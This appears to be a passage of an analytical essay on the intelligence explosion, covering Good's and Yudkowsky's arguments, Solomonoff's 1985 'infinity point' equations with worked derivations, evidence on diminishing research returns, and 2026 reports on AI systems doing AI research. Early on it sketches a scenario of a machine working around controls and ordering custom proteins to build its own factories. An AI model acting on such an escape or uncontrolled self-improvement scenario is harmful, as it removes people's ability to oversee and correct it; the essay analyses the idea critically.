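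Yudkowsky replies that a machine could improve for some time without new factories, by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing time on existing computers. He adds that a reactor doesn't resist when somebody inserts a control rod, while an intelligent agent looks for ways around obstacles, so s itself might fall. In his scenario, the machine can work out protein structures by the time the easy gains run out, and it then orders custom proteins by email to build its own tiny factories. AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of most known proteins without any runaway self-improvement, and no such factories followed. The scenario remains possible, but the step from an intellectual feat to new hardware is evidently not automatic. Software research also faces more physical limits than he implies, because testing a new way to train a large model takes a lot of computer time.

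A machine could surpass every engineer at designing engines and bridges without knowing how to make anything more intelligent. Good's definition formally covers designing minds, since that is an intellectual activity too. But people are bad at designing minds, so a machine that is far better at it than they are may still not achieve much.

Igor Aleksander, another sceptic, argued that designing a system more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that learning and artificial evolution can produce abilities that their designers don't understand. Language models support his reply, since developers choose a network and a training method, and the model acquires its abilities in training. For the loop to work, a machine therefore needs to be good at choosing networks and training methods, which is much closer to ordinary engineering.

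The successor must also be better at the work of designing machines. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a sceptical forum post, compares AI with flight. The first aircraft were not generally superior to birds, and aircraft still cannot match birds or insects for energy efficiency or manoeuvrability. This is a good argument against expecting a machine to become better at everything at once. It is weaker against the loop, because a machine needs to improve only in whatever helps it make the next machine, and aircraft became very useful without matching birds in every respect.

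This objection sometimes rests on a cruder one, that nobody can make anything cleverer than themselves. The cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby (1956) answered it by comparing intelligence with muscle power. He argued that a workman supplies about a tenth of a horsepower and controls a thousand, and that an "intelligence-amplifier" with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. That figure is meaningless, because IQ ranks people against one another and doesn't measure an amount. But the comparison shows that a designer's ability need not limit what the design can do, and chess programs have since beaten the people who wrote them.

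### A loop that starts weakly

Besides a specialist designer, other machines short of Good's definition might start the loop. Muehlhauser and Salamon start their intelligence explosion at human-level AI. Chalmers notes that in principle a system far below human level could start it, if it could improve itself or design a better successor. He calls people the clearest example of a system with that capacity, and is unsure whether anything less intelligent has it. Neither case includes a mixed team, in which machines do part of the design work and people do the rest.

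Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes how such a mixture might develop across the economy. Expensive machines first take only the few jobs where they have the strongest advantage, mostly making human workers more productive and raising wages. Later they take over most jobs, and wages can fall. If AI research follows the same course, it will speed up long before any machine can do all of it.

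The formula for factories also shows that this might begin slowly. Suppose machines do a share of the design work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their old pace. The work then goes 1.25 times as fast if the machines' share is 20%, twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Automating the first half of the work therefore speeds it up less than automating the last few per cent, and an observer in the early stages could easily mistake the loop for ordinary progress.

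A weak feedback loop need not lead to an intelligence explosion. Engineers have used computers to help design computers since around the time Good wrote. In their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools improve one another so well that it outgrows all its rivals. Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse and deliberately used its own tools to build better ones. Engelbart's ideas spread around the world, but his laboratory did not become dominant. In Yudkowsky's terms, either its k, the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to, was too low, or the returns went to everybody else.

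Good came close to considering a gradual start in 1959, when he required only a "good enough" designer, but he also expected a very quick change once machines neared the critical size. He therefore valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. By 1965 he expected a sharper division, and the abstract of his paper has people constructing the first ultraintelligent machine and ultraintelligent machines designing all the later ones. If the loop starts weakly, machines will already have done much of the design work on the first one, and people can measure how much of that work machines do today.

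## Solomonoff's 1985 equations and the infinity point

Feedback between machines and their design can speed up progress without limit even if no machine becomes cleverer than a human researcher, as long as machines keep getting cheaper and each one counts as an extra researcher. Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put this idea into two equations whose solution becomes infinite after a finite number of years, at a moment he called the "infinity point". The five-page paper appeared in *Human Systems Management* and does not cite Good.

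Solomonoff (1926–2009) studied physics at the University of Chicago and took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. In 1960 he published algorithmic probability, a method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. He worked independently for most of his life, from 1970 through his one-man company, Oxbridge Research. His wife, Grace Solomonoff, recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026) that as a student he called for a conference on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, and that nobody responded. She describes the infinity point as an early version of the "Singularity" that Ray Kurzweil later made popular.

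### Seven milestones

Solomonoff divided the development of AI into seven milestones and gave rough intervals between them. The table adds up those intervals from 1985, with "a few years" counted as three.

| Milestone | His timing | Dates on his full range | Dates on his likelier range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the Dartmouth workshop | Already past | 1956 | 1956 |
| B: a general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years, more likely 2 to 25 | 1986 to 2035 | 1987 to 2010 |
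| C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B | 1991 to 2045 | 1992 to 2020 |
| D: a computer that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | 5 to 10 years after B | 1991 to 2045 | 1992 to 2020 |
| E: problem solving near human level in the fields the machine is built for | A few years after C and D | 1994 to 2048 | 1995 to 2023 |
| F: the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E | 2004 to 2058 | 2005 to 2033 |
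| G: many times that capacity | About 11 years after 10,000 brain-sized machines cost $100 million | About 2036 | About 2036 |

The dates are on the early side, because Solomonoff wrote that C and D might take "as little as" five or ten years. An online transcription of the paper opens with a list, compiled by the transcriber, that puts G between 2022 and 2076. Solomonoff himself tied the timing of G to the price of hardware.

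Milestone D is the easiest to score. Language models such as GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) can read almost any English text and answer questions about it, so D arrived at the end of the more likely range or just after it. Solomonoff was also right that the machine would have to learn the meanings of words, because they vary too much with context for anyone to program them by hand. He was wrong to expect that teachers would start it on very simple sentences, as with a child.

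Milestone B is harder to score. Solomonoff called it the most critical bottleneck and wanted the theory to cover learning, the invention of new concepts, the useful storage of information and the design of suitable computers. Developers now have a method that does much of this, but no accepted theory of why it works so well. Either the method counts as B, or D arrived without B. Solomonoff had allowed that something "superficially like" E might come without a theory. He had in mind Japan's "fifth generation" project, which aimed to put many expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge, into one very large computer. He doubted that it would go far, because he suspected that much human thinking is unconscious and works differently from the conscious thinking that such programs imitate.

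AI has arguably reached Milestone E in mathematics, where systems were solving open problems by 2026. But it has not clearly done so in computer science, the field that mattered most to Solomonoff, because the same systems still design poor experiments.

Solomonoff gave no probabilities, so his forecasts cannot be given a Brier score. His ranges have held up better than Good's, mainly because they are much wider. Good's 1970 estimate extended ten years past 1994, while Solomonoff allowed up to fifty years for his next milestone alone. As of late 2026, none of Solomonoff's full ranges had run out.

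### The two equations

The mathematics starts after E, when a machine can do the work of a human computer scientist. Solomonoff used three quantities:

- c is the size of the community that advances computing, counting both people and machines. It is 1 at the start, when everybody in it is human.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start.
- R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has.

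The spending equation describes how fast the community grows:

dc/dt = Rx

The progress equation describes how fast computing gets cheaper:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The left side of the progress equation is the proportional growth rate of x, so a community twice as large makes computing cheaper twice as fast. Solomonoff estimated that in 1985 the price of computing was halving about every four years. The equation should reproduce that pace when c = 1, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

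He printed the combined result without the steps, but they are short.

1. The progress equation is the same as dx/dt = Acx.
2. Dividing the spending equation by this cancels x on the right and leaves dc/dx = R/(Ac).
3. So Ac dc = R dx. Adding up both sides from the start, where c and x are both 1, gives A(c² − 1)/2 = R(x − 1).
4. Rearranging gives Rx = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, and Rx is dc/dt.

The result is

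dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the square, the solution becomes infinite in finite time. Once c is large, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, so infinitely many fit into two years. When c is large, the time left until it becomes infinite is about 2/(Ac), or 11.5/c years. By contrast, a quantity that grows in proportion to itself, like money in a savings account, takes the same time to double each time and never becomes infinite.

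Chalmers calls this kind of process a "speed explosion", as distinct from Good's intelligence explosion. In its simplest form, machines design faster chips and then run on them, so they finish the next design sooner. Solomonoff's machines do not need to think faster, because falling prices let the same budget buy more of them. His version also does not require measuring intelligence, since people can count researchers and look up prices.

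The exact time to infinity is

T = ∫<sub>1</sub><sup>∞</sup> dc / [A(c² − 1)/2 + R]

With b = 2R/A − 1, and b above zero, this works out as

T = 2 arctan(√b) / (A√b)

For R = 1, b is 10.54, its square root is 3.247, the arctangent is 1.272, and T is 4.52 years. When R is below about 0.087, b is negative and a logarithm replaces the arctangent. Solomonoff's printed values differ slightly.

| R | T as printed (years) | T recomputed (years) |
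|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

His figures are all about a tenth of a year too long, which makes no difference to the forecast. He did not explain how he got them. If he solved the equation in small steps on a computer, the simplest method would make them too long, because it keeps growth constant within each step.

Spending less delays the infinity point surprisingly little, because a buyer with less money only has to wait until machines are cheaper. Cutting R from 0.1 to 0.01 almost doubles the wait, and cutting it to 0.001 makes the wait about 34 years. The infinity point fails to arrive only if R is exactly zero, in which case c stays at 1 and the price of computing keeps falling at its old rate forever.

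### What happens on the way to infinity

Solomonoff himself warned that infinities in science usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". He thought the critical part was the continued fall in the price of computing, which had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He saw enough new ones coming for several more tenfold improvements, but for anything after that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

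He therefore claimed only that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years that R = 0.1 allows, which would bring milestone G. To illustrate this, he asked readers to imagine a century of novelties, including relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, fusion bombs, lasers and computers, all arriving in a single year. Progress at that rate would easily meet Good's standard for "explosive".

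But replacing infinity with a hundredfold increase changes the forecast less than it seems to. The table shows what the equations give for R = 0.1, starting in 2025, the date his hardware prices imply.

| Size of community (c) | Years after the start | Approximate date | Time for the price of computing to halve | Computing per dollar (x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2025 | 4 years | 1 |
| 2 (milestone F) | 5.3 | 2030 | 2 years | 3.6 |
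| 10 | 9.8 | Late 2034 | 5 months | 87 |
| 100 (milestone G) | 10.9 | Late 2035 | 2 weeks | 8,700 |
| Infinite | 11.0 | 2036 | None | Infinite |

The community reaches a hundred times its original size only six weeks before the infinity point. For G to arrive on time, the equations would have to hold for about 99% of the time leading up to that point.

The equations would almost certainly fail sooner, because they leave out factories and electricity. Between c = 10 and c = 100, computing would have to become a hundred times cheaper in about a year, with the price halving every two weeks by the end. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to pass through the factory. By then a machine that cost $10,000 in 2025 would cost little more than a dollar, while the electricity to run a modern AI chip for a year costs about $600 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Unless the machines also became thousands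 of times more energy-efficient, the electricity bill would stop the community from growing.

An older example of such a curve dates from 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted past population growth with an equation that became infinite on 13 November 2026. That day has since passed with about eight billion people alive. The growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and then fallen as families had fewer children, which the equation did not allow for. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical study of growth equations of this type, researchers who now apply similar equations to software also treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction.

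### The price of a brain

Solomonoff guessed that in 1985 hardware with the computing power of a human brain would cost about $10 million. If the price halved every four years, it would be about $310,000 by 2005 and just under $10,000 by 2025. He took the human community to be worth 10,000 such machines, so matching it would have cost $100 billion in 1985 and would cost about $100 million in 2025. With spending of $10 million a year, R is 0.1, and the equations reach infinity eleven years later, around 2036. The infinity point therefore can't be scored as a miss yet, but the 2025 price can be checked.

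The most thorough estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, who consulted more than thirty experts for Open Philanthropy, found it plausible that between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second would be enough, and thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> would be. He based the range mainly on how much computing it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail, and warned readers to treat the numbers as tentative.

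By Carlsmith's figures, a chip that could do 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second cost about $10,000 in 2020. Ten of them, enough for his central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup>, would have cost about $100,000, four times what Solomonoff's path gives for that year. Nvidia's later H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> of the low-precision operations that AI uses each second, and it has typically sold for around $30,000. American consumer prices roughly tripled between 1985 and 2025, so if Solomonoff meant 1985 dollars, his $10,000 is also about $30,000 in today's money.

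The match is very close, but it is partly luck. Uncertainty about the brain's computing power alone would allow a price anywhere from $300 to $3 million for a chip of the right size. He was also badly wrong about 1985. That year's fastest supercomputer, the Cray-2, did just under two billion operations a second and cost more than $10 million. At that rate, 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would have cost over $5 trillion, about half a million times his guess. Even the bottom of Carlsmith's range would have cost more than $50 billion.

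Solomonoff also greatly underestimated how fast computing prices would fall. From the Cray-2 to the H100, the price of computing halved about every year and a half to two years, depending on whether one compares operations of the same precision. Because he had started with far too low a price for computing power equal to a brain's, the two errors cancelled around 2025.

In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff corrected himself in the right direction, but not nearly enough. He suspected that his estimate for 1985 was low by a factor of three to ten, which, given his halving time, would delay the start by six to thirteen years. He also suspected that he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community by at least as much, and probably much more, which would bring the start forward again.

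Solomonoff's worry about new technologies turned out to be premature. His path requires computing to become nearly nine million times cheaper between 1985 and milestone G. By 2025 the real price had fallen by a factor of at least six million, and by far more for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. The chip industry achieved this reduction over four decades with human researchers.

### What actual spending would do

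Solomonoff's equations reach infinity by 2036 with spending of $10 million a year. AI companies now spend thousands of times as much. At $10 billion a year, still a low figure, R is 100 and T is 0.52 years. OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre plan comes to $125 billion a year, which makes R 1,250 and T about 55 days. If the process had started at the beginning of 2025, spending $10 billion a year would have led to the infinity point by July.

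Nothing of the kind has happened, and this is just as clear if one counts chips instead of dollars. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a company with a cluster of 100,000 H100s has the computing power of 100,000 human brains, ten times as many as in the community Solomonoff had in mind. In his terms, c should already be at least 11, and the price of computing should halve every four or five months.

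One could reply that Solomonoff made the human community too small. He estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers advance computer science, and the field has grown enormously since. If it had a million people, matching them with $10,000 machines would cost $10 billion, so spending that much each year would make R only 1. The infinity point would then be four and a half years away, and we shouldn't expect to have seen it by late 2026. But the pace of progress should still have doubled within eleven months of the start, and there has been no sign of that in chip prices.

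The better explanation is that the hardware people bought has not done the work of researchers. The spending equation converts each dollar directly into research capacity, which makes sense only for machines that have reached milestone E. Solomonoff stated that condition himself, so the absence of an infinity point does not refute his equations. It does count against combining them with his hardware timetable, because the hardware arrived roughly on schedule without producing machine researchers.

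Carlsmith gives several reasons why the two can differ. A computer also needs enough memory and has to move information quickly, and someone has to create the software, which may be very hard. Training an AI system takes far more computing than using it. One image-recognition network needed a billion times as many operations to train as to classify a single picture. Companies also use many of their chips to serve customers rather than to do research. AI systems do some of the research at the companies that build them, but buying another chip does not add the equivalent of another computer scientist.

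### Eighteen times the researchers

The progress equation also applies to human researchers, so economists have been able to test it without waiting for milestone E. It is a standard assumption in economic growth theory, where it means that a constant number of researchers can keep a technology improving at a constant percentage rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested it on several industries, including computer chips, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

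They measured the output of chip research using Moore's law, the regularity that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. To measure the input, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts grew steadily at about 35% a year.

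If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, as Solomonoff assumed, the doubling time would have shrunk from two years to about 41 days by 2014. Instead, each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years, and by 2014 it was an eighteenth of its 1971 level.

The size of the rise depends on which spending one counts. Bloom and colleagues got a factor of only 8 when they weighted each firm's research by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. Counting only Intel and AMD gave a factor of 352, but that figure doesn't represent the industry as a whole, because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of total spending in 1971 and later grew very large. Even a factor of 8, with no increase in the rate of progress, is incompatible with strict proportionality. The published version, *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones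 and colleagues, 2020), kept 18 as the headline figure.

Transistor counts may not exactly track Solomonoff's x, the computing power that a dollar buys. Spillovers from other sciences are unlikely to explain the result, because they would make chip researchers look more productive, not less. The economists were more concerned that they might have missed some spending in the early years, which would exaggerate the rise in spending.

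Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary from an American economic research organisation, objects to the word "harder". It counts 25 doublings in chip density since the early 1970s, an increase of about 32 million times. It calls it odd to be surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million takes 25 times as many researchers as going from one to two. Measured by the transistors they add, today's researchers are each more than a million times as productive as their predecessors.

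This objection helps Solomonoff's spending equation, which depends on how much computing a dollar buys, not on the percentage growth in that amount. If each percentage gain is harder to achieve than the last but adds far more machines, the feedback loop may still produce runaway growth. The objection doesn't help his progress equation, which he wrote in percentages.

### When harder ideas stop the blow-up

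To settle this, one can let research get harder in the progress equation. The general form is

d(ln x)/dt = A c<sup>λ</sup> x<sup>−β</sup>

Here λ describes how progress changes when more researchers work at the same time. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work and above 1 if they help one another. The exponent β describes how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. Solomonoff's original model has λ = 1 and β = 0.

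The same steps as before give the condition for a blow-up.

1. Dividing the spending equation by the new progress equation gives dc/dx = (R/A) x<sup>β</sup> c<sup>−λ</sup>.
2. So c<sup>λ</sup> dc = (R/A) x<sup>β</sup> dx. Adding up both sides shows that, when c and x are large, c<sup>λ+1</sup> grows in proportion to x<sup>β+1</sup>.
3. So c is proportional to x<sup>(β+1)/(λ+1)</sup>.
4. Putting this into the progress equation makes the growth rate of x proportional to x<sup>(λ−β)/(λ+1)</sup>.

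If λ is greater than β, the exponent in step 4 is positive, so the growth rate rises as computing gets cheaper and x becomes infinite in finite time. If they are equal, growth settles at a steady percentage rate. If λ is smaller, growth slows and x never becomes infinite.

Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1 and estimated β for chips by dividing the 7% yearly fall in research productivity by the 35% growth in transistor counts, which gives 0.2. They note that economists don't agree on λ, but the ratio λ/β, often called the returns to research, doesn't depend on that choice. Steady growth requires λ times the growth rate of research to equal β times the growth rate of the technology, so the ratio is 35/6.8, or about 5. Even the measure that uses Intel and AMD alone gives a ratio of about 2.6, so chips satisfy the condition comfortably.

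So the equations still reach infinity in finite time when they account for the best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. With λ = 1, β = 0.2 and the other values unchanged, T for R = 0.1 rises from 11.0 to 14.6 years, which moves the infinity point from 2036 to about 2039. For R = 100, T rises from six months to just under eight. In the late stages, each halving of the price takes about 76% as long as the one before, compared with 71% in the original equations.

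Most other fields do much worse than chips. The table uses the β values that Bloom and colleagues calculated with λ = 1.

| What researchers were improving | β | λ/β | Is λ greater than β? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor counts | 0.2 | 5 | Yes |
| Market value of listed firms (three decades) | 0.9 | 1.1 | Barely |
| Sales of listed firms (three decades) | 1.1 | 0.9 | Not quite |
| Productivity of the whole American economy | 3.4 | 0.3 | No |
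| Maize yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | No |

The condition also matters only where the product of research helps to do more research. Better maize doesn't increase the number of agronomists, but cheaper chips would supply more machine researchers if machines could do the work. Chips also have the mildest diminishing returns of the technologies on the list, which makes diminishing returns less likely to prevent a blow-up.

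For the whole economy, a blow-up through ideas alone looks unlikely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4, which gives a ratio of 0.31. But an explosion by Good's standard does not need an infinity, and the paper calculates that a fast enough rise in AI research effort could still produce more than 300 years of technological progress, at the usual pace, within a decade.

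*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows how the economy might reach an infinity point anyway. Let r be λ/β, and let d describe how much output rises when the economy increases every input it can produce, such as machines and buildings. If doubling all of them doubles output, d is 1. In the paper's model, output becomes infinite in finite time whenever r + d is above 1. With r at about 0.32, d needs to be above about 0.68. It is well below that today because the economy can't manufacture people, but it would come close to 1 if machines could replace them. Solomonoff's equations reach infinity without increasing these inputs, because he held spending constant and all the growth came from cheaper chips.

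Researchers have since applied the same condition to software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) both require λ to exceed β, assuming that better software increases the amount of machine research in proportion.

In his afterthought, Solomonoff in effect claimed that λ is well above 1 for machines. He argued that multiplying a machine's capacity by n multiplies its scientific output by much more than n, because its parts can share everything they know, whereas two scientists communicate through a very narrow channel. This is plausible for a single large machine but less so for ten thousand copies of one machine, which may all have the same ideas.

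More recent models address an assumption Solomonoff left in his spending equation, that each machine is a complete researcher. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), technology and output become infinite in finite time only after automation passes a threshold, which depends on how much of the work machines can do in both research and ordinary production. Below that threshold, cheaper machines do not have this effect.

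*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the returns from more efficient AI and from more capable AI, and finds that an intelligence explosion happens only if both are high enough. In Solomonoff's equations only efficiency improves, because he assumed the machines could already do the whole job.

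## How much AI contributes to building AI

Solomonoff's equations, like Good's argument, assume a machine that can do a researcher's whole job. The AI systems of late 2026 do part of it, and their developers have begun to publish figures on how large that part is. Doing a large part of the job does not by itself amount to recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, points out that the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next, and that a better component may not make a system better at research in general. It also says that anyone who claims autonomous self-improvement should specify how much people still do and at which points.

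### Four stages

The loop could close gradually, as people hand over more of the work.

| Stage | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tool | Writes code that an engineer has asked for | Decide, design, check and run everything |
| Set research tasks | Carries out a task with a defined goal, such as making a program faster | Choose the question and the measure of success |
| Leading projects under supervision | Completes most of a project from a general request | Set priorities, supervise and judge the results |
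| Working without people | Finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution into use | Nothing essential |

Epoch AI has a finer scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

By late 2026 the leading companies had moved past using AI only as a coding tool and were well into assigning it research tasks. Anthropic also reports a substantial amount of AI-led work. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that its systems work without people. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and the most thorough outside test of AI-led research went badly.

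### Code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase in May. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts lines entering production that its records attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the records have gaps and people did not write all the remaining lines by hand. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

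Lines of code are a poor measure of research, however. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If writing code used to take half of an engineer's day, automating all of it only doubles the work done. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, and a company that had to pay for those four years would probably have left the errors unfixed.

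People also still have to read the code. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and it now has an automated reviewer check every proposed change. Staff tested this reviewer on old changes and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website. Many staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own, though some disagree.

Asking researchers how much faster they work with AI addresses the question more directly. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) considered an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report, to be little evidence either way because of the sample size,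 the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up. It also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

### Set research tasks

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

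This is good evidence that models have overtaken people at one kind of task, trying many changes and keeping whatever helps. It is not evidence that Anthropic trains its own models 52 times as fast. The company explains that the result depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code is, and engineers have presumably removed most of the easy waste from the code that trains its main models.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and a combined 800 hours of work, ten times what two people work in a normal week. The agents devised every experiment themselves,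 but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

Anthropic also tried to measure models' judgement. It found 129 moments in real sessions at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It chose the best model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

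Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, which makes the result less impressive. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, models won only about 20% of the time. If both percentages held generally, the model would beat researchers overall only if they chose badly at more than two-thirds of such moments. The rise over time is more informative because the test stayed the same, although the judge was also a Claude model and could be biased.

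OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met its target of building an "automated research intern" by that month. The company defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

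According to the same report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the intern's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The figure is useful because it covers work that researchers actually wanted done, but an intervention could be anything from a one-word correction to a complete change of approach.

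By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Until June it had used less agent time than human time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs for 24 hours on a hopeless idea adds three eight-hour days to the total.

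OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by research phase, using categories from Epoch AI. Every category grew between January and August, and technical help and monitoring of training runs were among the fastest-growing. High-level planning remained a minimal share. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the word fragments that models produce, so planning would look small even if agents did much of it, because deciding which experiment to run takes far fewer words than writing the program for it.

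### Leading projects under supervision

In September Anthropic published a prototype "R&D Automation Index", which rates the company's own work on Epoch's scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was fully autonomous. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March, a minor difference.

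Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating. A model may misjudge who led a project when it has only written records to go on, and its ratings could in principle be biased toward Anthropic's account. The index also doesn't measure how good the work was, only who did it. The increase is so large that rating errors probably can't account for all of it, unless staff also changed how they record their work.

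Even if the 26% of the work that Claude leads took people no time, all the work together would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come from the work that Claude and the staff do together.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI-led research from outside the companies. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the structure of language models' personas and how far people can control them. The other was about how a model for tabular data can detect changes in the data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and a supply of rented chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers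 then reviewed the results as they would for the conference.

They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, however, including large literature reviews, repairs to broken computing set-ups and hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%. Most of them were therefore too pessimistic about the engineering but right to doubt the research.

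The agents started with ideas much like the original authors', then tested them on small or artificial data sets and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent. AI reviewers criticised their drafts, and in fifteen rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats until they could describe the paper as honest, instead of rethinking the work. They also knew the conference's page limit, but both papers exceeded it.

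Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the verdicts were not close, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own software, it failed in nearly all the same ways. Stronger models have come out since, but METR found in November that newer models designed no useful tests of AI systems, which suggests that they still lack the same kind of judgement.

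Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of the work at the leading companies is open-ended research and how much is steady improvement towards a fixed target. The importance of their result depends on this. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If that is right, agents could speed up AI development a great deal even if they never write a good conference paper. The argument is plausible for the next model or two, but weaker for a loop that has to run for many generations, because somebody must find new methods when the old ones stop producing gains.

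### The dispute over speed

People inside and outside the companies disagree about whether AI's contributions have made AI progress faster. Amodei says progress is now drastically faster. Anthropic's own system card, the safety report that comes with a model, reports no sustained doubling of the pace, and Naam reads OpenAI's data as flat. OpenAI describes the same period more favourably, saying its agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July at several difficulty levels.

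Part of the disagreement comes from confusing activity with progress. Lines of code, hours of agent time and numbers of experiments have all risen steeply, but they are inputs. OpenAI does not expect the overall pace of research to keep up with them, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. So an engineer can feel four times as fast while the company's models improve at nearly their old rate.

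Faster progress would not show how much AI contributes either. Anthropic's main public evidence for acceleration is that METR's time horizon now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. But in the same years, companies were increasing the computing used in training four- to fivefold a year and their staff two- to threefold. More chips and more people would speed up progress even without help from AI. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, but the company notes that it also had far more computing than in 2025.

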